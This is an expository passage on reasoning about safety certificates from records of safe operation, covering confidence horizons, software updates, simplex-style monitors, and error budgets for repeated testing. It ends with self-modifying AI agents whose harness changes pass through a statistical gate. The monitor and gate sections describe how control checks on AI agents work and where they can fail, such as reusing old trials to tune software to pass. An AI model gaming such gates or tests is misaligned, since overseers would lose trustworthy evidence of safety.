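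Finally, a design fault in the verified copy comes back with every restart. If the robot's software mistakes a glass door for open space, it will do so again every morning. Likewise, a flaw in the clean copy of an AI agent returns each time an operator restarts the agent from that copy. The repeated-cycle formula still holds, but p now includes the chance of meeting a glass door, and no choice of interval will lower it.

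An attacker can exploit such a fault by repeating the same attack after each restart. Abdi et al. and Arroyo et al. randomize some details of the program, such as the order in which it creates its tasks, so that an attack that worked once may not work again. Li, Wang and Zhang object that a failed attempt can still crash the program. Their system, Gecko, identifies the part of the program the attack came through, switches it off and runs a simpler substitute. The control tasks met 83.3% of their deadlines during recovery, and the protection slowed the software by about 8% on average. Gecko needs a detector to notice the attack, whereas restarting on a timer does not.

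A more direct solution is to correct the fault in the copy. *Self-Healing by design* suggests that the regular restart could load a patched version approved by the vendor. This would remove the known fault, but the old certificate would not cover the patched system.

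## What does a record of safe operation justify about the next period?

Once a warehouse robot has worked for a year without striking anyone, its owner has evidence that did not exist when the maker wrote the safety certificate. If neither the robot nor the warehouse has changed, that record should count towards a renewal. How long a renewal it can justify depends mostly on what the owner had reason to believe before the year began.

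### What testing alone can show

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the best result a test can give, in which a program runs for a time t₀ and never fails. They assumed a constant failure rate and an assessor who knows nothing about that rate beforehand. The chance of no failure over a further time t is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

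An assessor who knows nothing except that a robot has run for a year without a collision can give it only a 50% chance of a second year without one. The chance of ten more years without one is one in eleven. If the owner wants a 99% chance of no collision, the record justifies less than four more days of operation.

Testing cannot show that a system has a very low failure rate. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion hours. This target is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But before an assessor could expect even odds of another billion hours without failure, the system would have to run for a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years.

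Fixing faults during a test helps less as the test goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure kept rising as engineers removed faults, but total testing time grew faster, from 22 times that average after 40 failures to 70 times after 130 failures.

Self-driving cars face the same arithmetic. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse. If F is the human death rate per mile, the distance is

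n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles

Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If their death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take the same cars about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

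A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, could cover 275 million miles in under seven months. But the developer would already have put the cars on public roads, and the test was supposed to inform that decision. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that Kalra and Paddock do not mention two aerospace studies that made similar arguments more than two decades earlier.

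### If the software may have no fault at all

The assessor behind the 50:50 result treats a failure rate of exactly zero as just one possible value among infinitely many. For simple, carefully checked software it can deserve much more weight than that. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from the probability P that a program has no relevant fault, meaning none that could cause the failure in question. Such a program never fails, however long it runs. If a faulty program would fail with probability q on each demand, the chance of surviving n demands is

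P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not change. The chance of survival over any period is therefore at least P, even for a system with no retirement date.

This lifetime guarantee is a statement of belief, because any particular program either has a relevant fault or does not. If an assessor is good at judging programs and gives each of 100 programs a P of 0.9, about 90 should never fail, and some or all of the others eventually will.

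For a system with a long life, it can be easier to argue that the software has no relevant fault than to argue that its failure rate is low enough. If a system will face 10,000 demands, a 90% chance of no failure requires a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1 in 100,000. A 90% chance that the software has no relevant fault gives the same assurance. That chance also carries over to a customer who uses the software more heavily or differently, as long as the range of possible demands and the correct responses stay the same. A failure rate does not carry over in this way, because it depends on how often each kind of demand arises.

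Even a high probability that software is fault-free is a poor reason, by itself, to put people at risk. Suppose an aircraft's software has a 90% chance of being fault-free but would fail on 1% of flights if it had a fault. The chance of a failure within the first 100 flights is then more than 6%. Strigini and Povyakalo conclude that an assessor also needs some evidence that even faulty software would fail rarely. A record of safe operation can provide that evidence.

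Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this argument to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software. The main software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical of its four software levels and 26 for the least critical. Most concern documents and code, and none involves measuring a failure rate. Rushby and colleagues suggest that meeting more objectives makes regulators more confident that the software is fault-free.

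An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The test flights provide little evidence about safety over the whole lifetime, but they can support a much smaller claim about the first six months of service with only a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports another six months with more aircraft, and so on.

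Rushby and colleagues offered this as a theory of what regulators in effect do, and proposed ways to test it. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 software systems that met a given group of objectives might ever fail from the kind of fault those objectives target. Another was to count the systems in service that had never failed that way.

### The confidence horizon

To work out how long the next period can be, an assessor has to combine P with the record. The usual tool is Bayesian inference, which uses the evidence to update a prior, the set of probabilities the assessor held before seeing it. The calculation needs a probability for every possible pfd, and few assessors can justify so many. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) began a line of work, now called conservative Bayesian inference,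 in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds, among the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the worst answer.

In the simplest case, the assessor vouches only for P. The system has handled T demands without failure, and the owner wants to know its chance of handling kT more.

1. Suppose that the system, if faulty, fails each demand with probability q. A faulty system would have survived the record with probability (1 − q)ᵀ. Call this number y.
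2. A faulty system would survive both the record and the next kT demands with probability y¹⁺ᵏ.
3. A fault-free system survives both for certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance of surviving the next period, given the clean record, is

(P + (1 − P)y¹⁺ᵏ) / (P + (1 − P)y)

The assessor does not know q and therefore does not know y, so the guaranteed figure is the lowest value of this expression for y between 0 and 1. The expression equals 1 at both ends of that range and is lowest somewhere in between. When y is close to 1, the fault almost never causes a failure, so it hardly matters. When y is close to 0, the fault would almost certainly have caused a failure already, so a clean record means there is almost certainly no fault.

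For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the lowest value is 94%, at y ≈ 0.69. If the record is 1,000 demands long, y ≈ 0.69 corresponds to a fault that causes a failure about once in 2,700 demands. Such a fault had a 69% chance of causing no failure during the record and has an 84% chance of causing at least one in the next 5,000 demands.

Spreading the 10% of doubt over several values of q cannot give a lower answer. The chance of survival is below some level s exactly when

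P(1 − s) + (1 − P) × average of (y¹⁺ᵏ − sy) < 0

An average is never below its smallest term, so putting all the doubt on the worst value of y is at least as bad as spreading it over several values in any proportion.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this result into a rule for deploying new systems. The owner chooses a required chance of no failure, and P then determines k. The record can support that chance for at most kT of operation, a limit called the confidence horizon. Their table shows the P an assessor needs for different values of k.

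| Next period, as a multiple of the record | P for a 90% chance of no failure | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

An assessor whose prior probability P that the system has no fault is 0.82 can promise a 95% chance of no failure over a period as long as the record. Littlewood and Strigini's uninformed assessor could promise only 50%. For a period 100 times as long as the record, P has to be almost as high as the promised probability, so the record adds next to nothing. The record helps most with short extensions. Even an assessor who thinks a fault is as likely as not can promise 95% for a period one-fifth as long as the record.

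As long as no failure occurs, a longer record supports a longer window. If P is 0.92, a fixed group of robots with a planned life of 30 years needs five failure-free years to support a 95% chance of no failure in the remaining 25. If P is 0.9, an owner who renews one year at a time can promise about a 97.4% chance of no failure in the next year after one failure-free year, 99.3% after five and 99.6% after ten.

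### Growing the fleet

The confidence horizon counts operation, not calendar time, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. If a factory adds robots at a constant rate and they all work equally hard, the total operation so far grows with the square of the time t since production began. The horizon h then satisfies

(t + h)² = (1 + k)t², so h = (√(1 + k) − 1) × t

With k = 5, one clean year supports about 1.45 more years, compared with five for a fleet of constant size. With k = 3, it supports exactly one more year. The production rate does not matter as long as it stays constant.

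The horizon shrinks as soon as production speeds up. In an example from Bishop and colleagues with k = 5, a fleet that has grown steadily for five years has a horizon of 7.2 years. If the maker then doubles production, the horizon falls to 5.8 years. If production instead rises fourfold, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes three more clean years to return to 7.2. A maker already planning a new factory should count it in advance, so the horizon starts to shrink before the factory opens.

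The maker can limit the drop by expanding the fleet in steps. In another example, five vehicles run a pilot for two years. If the maker then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. The maker has to decide how much time it needs to notice a problem and respond before the period covered by the evidence ends.

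### Why the bounds should not be multiplied

Suppose the owner of a robot with a P of 0.9 always renews its certificate for as long as the robot has already run, so that k is 1 each time. After one year without failure, successive certificates cover year 2, years 3 and 4, years 5 to 8, and years 9 to 16. The certified chance of no failure is 97.4% for each window.

The product of the four promises is 89.9%, which is already below the 90% that P alone guarantees for an unlimited period. After 26 such windows, the product would be about 50%. Applying the formula once, from the end of year 1 to the end of year 16, gives 92.1%.

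The product is still a valid lower bound, but it is lower than necessary because the four calculations assume different priors. Each one assigns the assessor's entire 10% probability of a fault to whichever fault is worst for its own period. For year 2, that fault causes a failure about once in 1.4 years of running, while for years 9 to 16 it causes one about once in 11 years. Under any single prior, only a faulty robot can fail, so the chance of ever failing cannot exceed 10%.

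When part of a robot's estimated risk comes from doubt about whether it has a fault, each clean year reduces that doubt and so lowers the estimated risk for the next year. A clean year has no such effect if the robot's yearly hazard really is 1%.

The opposite mistake is to reuse one claim's worst-case prior for another claim. Suppose an assessor assumes that a faulty program would fail on almost every demand. Before any test, this is the most pessimistic assumption possible. After a single success, it implies that the program is almost certainly fault-free, which is far too optimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against using their worst-case prior for any claim except the one it was built for.

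### What kind of record counts

All these formulas assume that demands are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation when failures are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if the assessor has some doubt about this assumption.

In one example, the assessor starts 75% sure that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and needs to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If successes may come in long runs, a growing record without failures first raises the assessor's confidence and then lowers it, because an extremely long run of successes is reason to suspect that the test cases are too easy or that whoever checks the results is missing failures.

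The decline does not happen if the program may be fault-free, but the guaranteed confidence still has a ceiling. Suppose the assessor sees a 70% chance that the program is fault-free and a 10% chance that successes come in runs. The guaranteed confidence then levels off at about 87.5%, however long the record gets. To raise it further, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the test cases match real use.

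Conditions also have to stay the same. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, past operating hours count only if the software is identical, the environment and the mix of inputs match the intended use, and the method of detecting failures is perfect. Clean driving in summer is weak evidence of safety in winter, and a single test car cannot visit every region where a fleet will work. After a software update, the earlier hours no longer count unless someone can show how much of the evidence still applies.

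P also does not cover wear, because Strigini and Povyakalo's argument concerns design faults, which are present from the start or not at all. The warehouse robot's software may be fault-free while its brakes weaken every month, so the owner needs a separate argument for the brakes.

### Where P comes from

The confidence horizon depends on P, which is hard to justify. One source of evidence for it is the track record of the method that produced the software. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it succeeds again as (n + 1)/(n + 2). If success means software without a relevant fault, a P of 0.9 requires eight successes in a row and a P of 0.99 requires 98. The projects also have to be similar, and nobody can be certain that the earlier programs had no faults, only that none has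 appeared yet.

*A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995) presents a fuller model of evidence from earlier products, one that allows for differences between products in the same family. In this model, even excellent records for earlier products add only modestly to confidence in a new one.

A mathematical proof that the program is correct is another source of evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini note that it can mislead in two ways. The proof may contain a mistake, a risk they expected better techniques to reduce greatly. It may also be sound but apply to a description of the program and its surroundings that does not match reality, and better proof techniques do not help with that. The robot's software could be proven to stop it for every obstacle in its model of the warehouse, and the robot could still hit a person missing from that model.

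Expensive checking has sometimes missed very large faults. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

For some systems, nobody can defend a substantial P. Self-driving cars, like AI agents, rely on machine learning, and Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to show that such complex software is fault-free. They suggest that an assessor could instead give the probability that the pfd is below some very small value. In their example, the assessor is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, the risk of an accident in the first million kilometres is at most 1%, so the assessor can treat the 80% almost as if it were P.

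With a required 90% chance of no accident, the table gives k = 3. One test car that drives for a month without an accident therefore justifies three cars for the next month, and if those also have no accidents, they justify nine for the third. After a third month without an accident, the fleet has driven 13 car-months in total. If it stays at nine cars, this record justifies 39 more car-months, or about 4.3 months.

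This method works for a pilot programme but gives no lifetime guarantee. A car with exactly the permitted accident rate has only a 37% chance of driving 100 million kilometres without an accident, so 80% confidence that the car meets that rate guarantees only a 29% chance. To extend the guarantee, the developer needs new evidence, for example from simulation, that supports a lower rate or more confidence in the current one.

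### After a failure

A single failure invalidates the argument that the system is fault-free. If the assessor has vouched only for P, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next period then drops to zero, even if a million failure-free demands came before. Salako and Muhammad defend this result because the failure proves that a fault exists, and the assessor has given no reason to rule out a very high pfd. To avoid this, the assessor can state beforehand how high the pfd could plausibly be if the system is not fault-free.

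Salako and Muhammad also show how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. To be 99% sure that a system will handle 46 more demands without failure, an assessor whose prior treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) as equally likely needs 4,602 failure-free demands. In one version of the example, an assessor who vouches only for the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of pfd needs 46,861. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Many engineers would fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Earlier research that Salako and Muhammad cite found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

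The detail recorded about each failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out a planned manoeuvre. The software can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger. They asked how many failure-free decisions it would need after a first failure for the assessor to regain 95% confidence that it meets the required accuracy.

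As long as there are no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two types of failure. After about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, an assessor whose log names the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions, while one whose log records only that a failure occurred appears to need about a thousandth as many. If the assessor with the more detailed log cannot rule out that accurate software almost never makes one of the two errors, no number of clean decisions is enough.

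The vaguer log leads to a more optimistic result because it doesn't record which type of failure occurred. One possibility is that the software is accurate and its rare errors are nearly all needless interventions. This remains plausible if the log shows only "a failure", but becomes very unlikely if it shows a missed danger. An assessor with a vague log can stay on the safe side by repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that could have produced it and using the lowest result.

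### Doubt about the certificate itself

The same reasoning applies to a system that already has a proof of safety, because the proof may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly such assessments can occasionally fail. Let p be the probability that the certified failure rate is correct, L that rate, and H the worst rate the assessor considers possible if it is not. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

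p × L + (1 − p) × H

Suppose the maker has proved that a system fails at most once in 10 million demands, but the assessor sees a 10% chance that the proof is wrong and the real rate is 1 in 100. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 failure in 1,000 demands. More than 99.9% of that comes from the chance that the proof is wrong, so halving that chance would halve the estimate, while proving a rate of one in a billion would barely change it.

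Safe operation reduces this risk slowly. A thousand failure-free demands practically rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but not rates too small to have shown up yet. If the assessor allows for any of these smaller rates, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 25,000 after 1,000 failure-free demands and 1 in 250,000 after 10,000. After roughly 400,000, the doubt adds no more risk than the proved rate itself.

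A quicker way to reduce the risk is to add a second, weaker claim in case the first is wrong. Suppose a simple bumper switch cuts the robot's motors on contact, and the assessor is 99% sure that the switch would hold the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 even if the main proof is mistaken. The worst-case chance of failure on the first demand then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000.

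## What survives of a certificate when the system is updated?

If the maker updates the warehouse robot's software every month, the robot may work for ten years without building up more than a month's record on any one version.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only if it involved an identical system under identical conditions of use, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. The usual formulas for evaluating this evidence assume a constant failure rate, which new software can change. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, conclude that even a component with a repaired bug usually has to count as a different component.

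The standard requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for its lowest safety level. A maker who replaces the software every month would need about 410 robots working around the clock to collect those hours before the next version. A European railway signalling standard recommends a million hours and at least two years of experience for the two highest levels, so a version used for only a month cannot meet that recommendation.

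The first flight of Ariane 5 shows why the strict rule is reasonable. The rocket reused, unchanged, a guidance unit from Ariane 4, where it had caused no failure in 116 flights. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and a number grew too large for the space the old program reserved for it. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the rocket was lost.

Salako and colleagues accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but point out that this rarely happens. An assessor can still learn something from the old record, though it is hard to work out how much.

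### How a new version can inherit an old record

Their alternative starts from a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, meaning that its probability of failure on demand is no higher. The evidence for φ can take several forms:

- The new version adds an independent safety monitor that can stop the machine. Unless the addition causes trouble of its own, the new version fails only where the old one would have failed too.
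- Engineers have removed known defects. Since repairs sometimes introduce new bugs, φ depends on how often similar repairs have made things worse.
- A different team has built a replacement with better methods. This shows that products of the new kind are usually better than products of the old kind, but not that this one is better than its predecessor.
- The system has not changed but moves to easier conditions, for example from a deliberately harsh test to normal use.

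The assessor also states a probability θ that each version meets a goal stricter than the requirement. The calculation then uses conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method behind the confidence horizon, but searches over pairs of failure rates instead of single rates.

One of their examples concerns a self-driving car that moves to a new city, and the same mathematics applies to a new version. The requirement is at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. The company is 90% sure that the car meets a goal of one per 10 billion miles in each city, and 95% sure that the new situation is no worse than the old. The least favourable beliefs that fit these statements are:

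| Old version | New version | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the strict goal | Meets the strict goal | 85% |
| Almost perfect | Just misses the requirement | 5% |
| Just misses the requirement | Just misses the requirement | 5% |
| Fails every time | Meets the strict goal | 5% |

One clean mile by the old version rules out the last row. The rest of the old record helps with the third row, which a few hundred million clean miles make very unlikely. Clean driving by the old version is no evidence against the second row, so only miles driven by the new version can count against it.

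Without any old record, the company would need 75.5 million clean miles to be 95% confident that the new version meets the requirement. With one, Salako and colleagues' formulas give these figures:

| Clean miles by the old version | New miles needed if φ is 95% | New miles needed if φ is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 44 million | 88 million |
| 460 million | 17 million | 92 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million | 188 million |
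| 100 billion | 1 billion | 1.1 billion |

If φ, the company's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, is only 80%, the claim adds nothing. The company has a 10% doubt about whether the new version meets the goal, which is smaller than its 20% doubt about the comparison. In the worst case, then, every bad new version follows an almost perfect old one, and the old version's record gives no evidence of the problem.

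Even at 95%, the benefit reverses when the old record is very long. A car that just met the strict goal would have ten fatal crashes in 100 billion miles on average, so a clean record of that length suggests that the old version was better than the goal requires. In the worst-case beliefs, a bad new version always follows an old version that good. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a belief, but nothing the assessor has stated rules it out.

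Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, exclude it by requiring φ to hold however good the old version was. They call this unconditional improvement. An added safety monitor can justify it, while a replacement built separately with better methods usually cannot, because an unusually good old product may be hard to match. Let p be the required failure rate, ε the strict goal and n the number of clean trials of the new version. Once the old record is long enough, the confidence that the new version meets the requirement is at least

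φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

With no new trials, this equals φ. In the driving example, a long record from the old version would therefore justify 95% confidence before the new version had driven any miles, and more old miles would never lower it. The old record alone cannot raise the confidence above φ. To reach 99%, the new version would still need 167 million clean miles, compared with 242 million without the old record.

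The method also applies when the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that drives in the same city through autumn and winter and then through spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of driving in the colder half of the year and 9% in the warmer half, so they set φ at 90%. After 200 clean scenarios in the warmer half, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the colder half raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 new scenarios would. A longer record from the colder half adds little more.

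They leave software changes to future work, but doubts about each change can add up when a robot is updated every month. If the maker is 95% sure each time that the update made the robot no worse, the chance that the robot is no worse than the original after twelve updates could be as low as 40%. If the doubts about different updates are independent, the chance that none of the twelve made the robot worse is 54%. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues had also left for later work the question of how to use records that span several changes. They add that an update meant to improve performance gives no reason to expect better safety.

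Machine learning makes φ harder to defend. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers using data from earlier versions of a learned component probably infeasible, because engineers cannot explain how the models work. An engineer who adds a monitor knows which part of the design changed, whereas retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input. A developer could instead count how often past retraining made the system less safe, but would have to test each version thoroughly enough to detect the change.

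### No credit for a repair

Many updates follow a failure. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this case after discussions about software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which requires 4,602 consecutive demands without a failure if the assessor starts with no information.

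If the software fails during the test, engineers have to repair it. Running the same test again on the repaired version ignores that failure, though it seems strict because it also gives no credit for the demands the software handled correctly beforehand. A program that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing a test of this length. If its maker runs the test 100 times without improving it, the program has a 63% chance of passing at least once.

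Littlewood and Wright therefore keep both the failure and the failure-free demands in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. One failure raises the required total to 6,635 demands, and two raise it to 8,402.

| First failure occurs on demand | Clean demands needed after the repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Under Littlewood and Wright's rule, an early failure makes the next test longer than the original and a late one makes it shorter, so the rule can be more lenient than starting again from zero. It also ignores the possibility that a repair makes the software worse, which they say would need further assumptions to model. An assessor who doubts the repair can express that doubt by setting φ below 1.

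### Reusing a proof

A mathematical proof survives an update if its assumptions and conclusion remain true. In the aisle example, the controller halves the robot's distance from the centre line at each step, and then a push moves the robot. If the push never exceeds 0.8 in either direction, a robot starting at the edge of the safe range ends the step at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 = 1.8 from the centre line, which is 0.2 inside the limit of 2. The safe range therefore remains a robust invariant set for any new controller whose commands differ from the old ones by at most 0.2, so the maker needs to check only the size of that difference.

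For a neural network, the maker first has to work out how much an update can change the output. If a network computes a weighted sum of 200 inputs between −1 and 1, and no weight changes by more than 0.0005, its output changes by at most 0.1. Larger networks pass signals through many layers, and a bound that considers each layer separately can become too loose to be useful.

Incremental verification, which rechecks only what a change affects, can still save work. A typical verifier computes bounds on the network's output over the whole range of inputs. If the bounds are too wide, it splits the range in two and tries again on each half. If the proof ends with 1,000 regions, the verifier has also tried 999 larger ones that failed, for a total of 1,999 calculations. For the updated network, it can start from the 1,000 final regions, which saves about half the calculations if they all pass.

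Margins in the old proof can save more work. If the proof covers 1,000 regions and 900 of them have enough margin to absorb any change in the output, the verifier has to check only the other 100. The saving shrinks as the update grows, and a network retrained from scratch may need a completely different division into regions.

### Keeping the certified part fixed

Another way to preserve a proof is to leave the changing software out of it and prove only a small monitor that checks every command. The proof then still applies when the maker replaces the software that issues the commands. The monitor can also be much easier to prove correct than the whole system. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much work a full proof can take with the operating system kernel seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof took some 200,000 lines and 25 to 30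 person-years.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its main flight controller is complex, and a simpler second controller, based on the older 747's, keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understand.

A car's monitor has a harder task because it must identify what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues describe a car driving in snow with a laser sensor, which measures the distance to whatever reflects each beam. A simple monitor might brake for snowflakes or, if it ignores scattered reflections, miss a motorcycle. A monitor that can tell the two apart needs complex software of its own, which is hard to prove correct.

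They therefore leave the interpretation to the main controller and have the monitor check the evidence. Before the car can drive on, the controller must select laser readings that reach far enough ahead and cover the car's path closely enough to leave no room for an obstacle above a certain size. The sensor signs each reading, so the controller cannot invent one. The controller may use any learned method to separate snowflakes from obstacles, and the maker can retrain that method at any time, because the monitor accepts only readings that show a clear path.

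The guarantee still depends on the sensors, brakes and steering, and it covers only the failures that the monitor checks for. If the monitor can miss a dangerous command, an update elsewhere can also change the system's overall risk. Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 dangerous commands. If the old controller issues one a week, the chance that one gets through in a year is about 0.5%. If an update raises the rate to ten a day, the yearly chance becomes about 31% with the same monitor.

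A monitor that blocks every dangerous command, whatever the controller proposes, does not have this weakness. The check that Brüdigam and colleagues run before each step is such a monitor. A bad update may still make the robot stop constantly, but it will not make it unsafe as long as disturbances stay within the assumed range.

### An error budget for endless updates

When no proof covers the updated part, the maker can test every new version before release. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 trials, and each version must complete enough trials without a failure that a version above this rate has at most a 5% chance of passing. If 100 versions in a row are just above the permitted rate, at least one will almost certainly pass.

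The maker can set a limit δ on the chance of ever accepting a bad version, and divide it among all future tests. Test number k gets

δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to exactly δ, however many updates follow. By the formula behind Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, test k needs at least ln(δₖ) / ln(1 − p) clean trials, where p is the permitted failure rate. With δ at 5% and p at 1 in 1,000, the lengths are:

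| Test number | Clean trials needed | Chance that a version with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 71% |
| 10 | 8,100 | 44% |
| 100 | 12,700 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 17,300 | 18% |

A robot updated monthly reaches test 100 in its ninth year. The tests get longer slowly, because each tenfold increase in the test number k adds only about 4,600 trials. Unlike a lifetime risk budget, this one requires longer tests over time but does not require the machine to become safer every year.

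The limit holds even if the maker uses the results of earlier tests to design the next version, as long as every test uses new trials. Repeating old trials would let the maker tune the software to pass them without making it safer. Retesting a version that failed also counts as a new test. With this protection, the tests reject more and more versions that are ten times better than required, as the last column of the table shows.

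The 5% limits the chance of ever accepting a version that fails more often than once per 1,000 trials, not the chance of failure in use. A robot that exactly meets the requirement and moves 300 pallets a day will fail about every three days.

### Agents that modify themselves

An AI agent built on a language model can rewrite its own instructions and tools, so updates may come many times a day without a person proposing them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system that keeps the language model fixed and lets the agent change only the software around the model (the harness) and the probability of choosing each strategy instruction from a short list.

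A gate runs the old and new versions of the harness on the same tasks with matching random seeds before adopting a change. It computes a lower bound on the improvement and accepts the change only if that bound rules out a loss larger than a small permitted amount. The statistical method stays valid when the gate checks the results after every round, whereas an ordinary test becomes misleading if someone checks repeatedly and stops when the results look favourable.

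Sengupta's error budget gives the k-th confirmation a share of δ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)), where δ is the total. These shares shrink more slowly than those based on 1/k². Under the 1-in-1,000 requirement from the earlier example, test 100 would need about 11,900 clean trials instead of 12,700. Replacing 3.39 with 2 would make the shares add up to 1.69 times δ.

Sengupta calls the log entry for each decision a certificate. It records whether the gate accepted the change and how much of the budget the decision used. Unlike a safety certificate, it does not bound the chance of failure over a stated window.

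The tests counted how many of 52 software repair tasks the agent solved. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, the full system solved 34, compared with 29 when its algorithms were switched off. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28, compared with 24. The full runs left out the harness gate because one round with it took about 90 minutes, while the other scheduled parts together took about seven. When Sengupta ran the gate alone, it accepted no changes, so the agent kept the configuration that had solved 29 tasks. This time it solved 36. If the same configuration's score can vary by seven tasks between runs, a gain of four or five in a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

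A smaller result supports Littlewood and Wright's caution about repairs. Many of the agent's code edits failed because the text they were meant to replace did not match the file. Removing stray formatting marks, which seemed the obvious cause, fixed none of the 34 failed edits on which the system tried it.

A change to the agent can change the situations it meets later, so the tasks that justified the change may no longer be typical. Sengupta subtracts a correction for this, but its size depends on a number the designer has to choose. The claim that the error budget still holds when the agent writes its own updates remains a conjecture.

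Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address a different risk, that a change which fixes some failures breaks tasks the agent used to do well. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a change could lower its average success rate on the other 80% by up to five percentage points. This could lower the overall success rate by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. To make up for that loss, the change must fix more than a fifth of the failed tasks. Their rule also adds a margin for measurement error.

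If each accepted change has a guaranteed minimum gain, those minimums add up over a series of changes. The combined guarantee holds with a stated probability as long as the error probabilities of the steps sum to no more than the permitted total. The steps do not have to be independent, but the agent needs fresh reference data after each accepted change.

The rule eventually stops accepting improvements. With the same five-point allowance, an agent scored only on success or failure could not get past a success rate of about 95%, because the possible loss would exceed the most it could still gain. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule that uses the losses measured for each change. It can go further, but even with the best possible rule, the minimum number of test runs grows as the remaining room for improvement shrinks.

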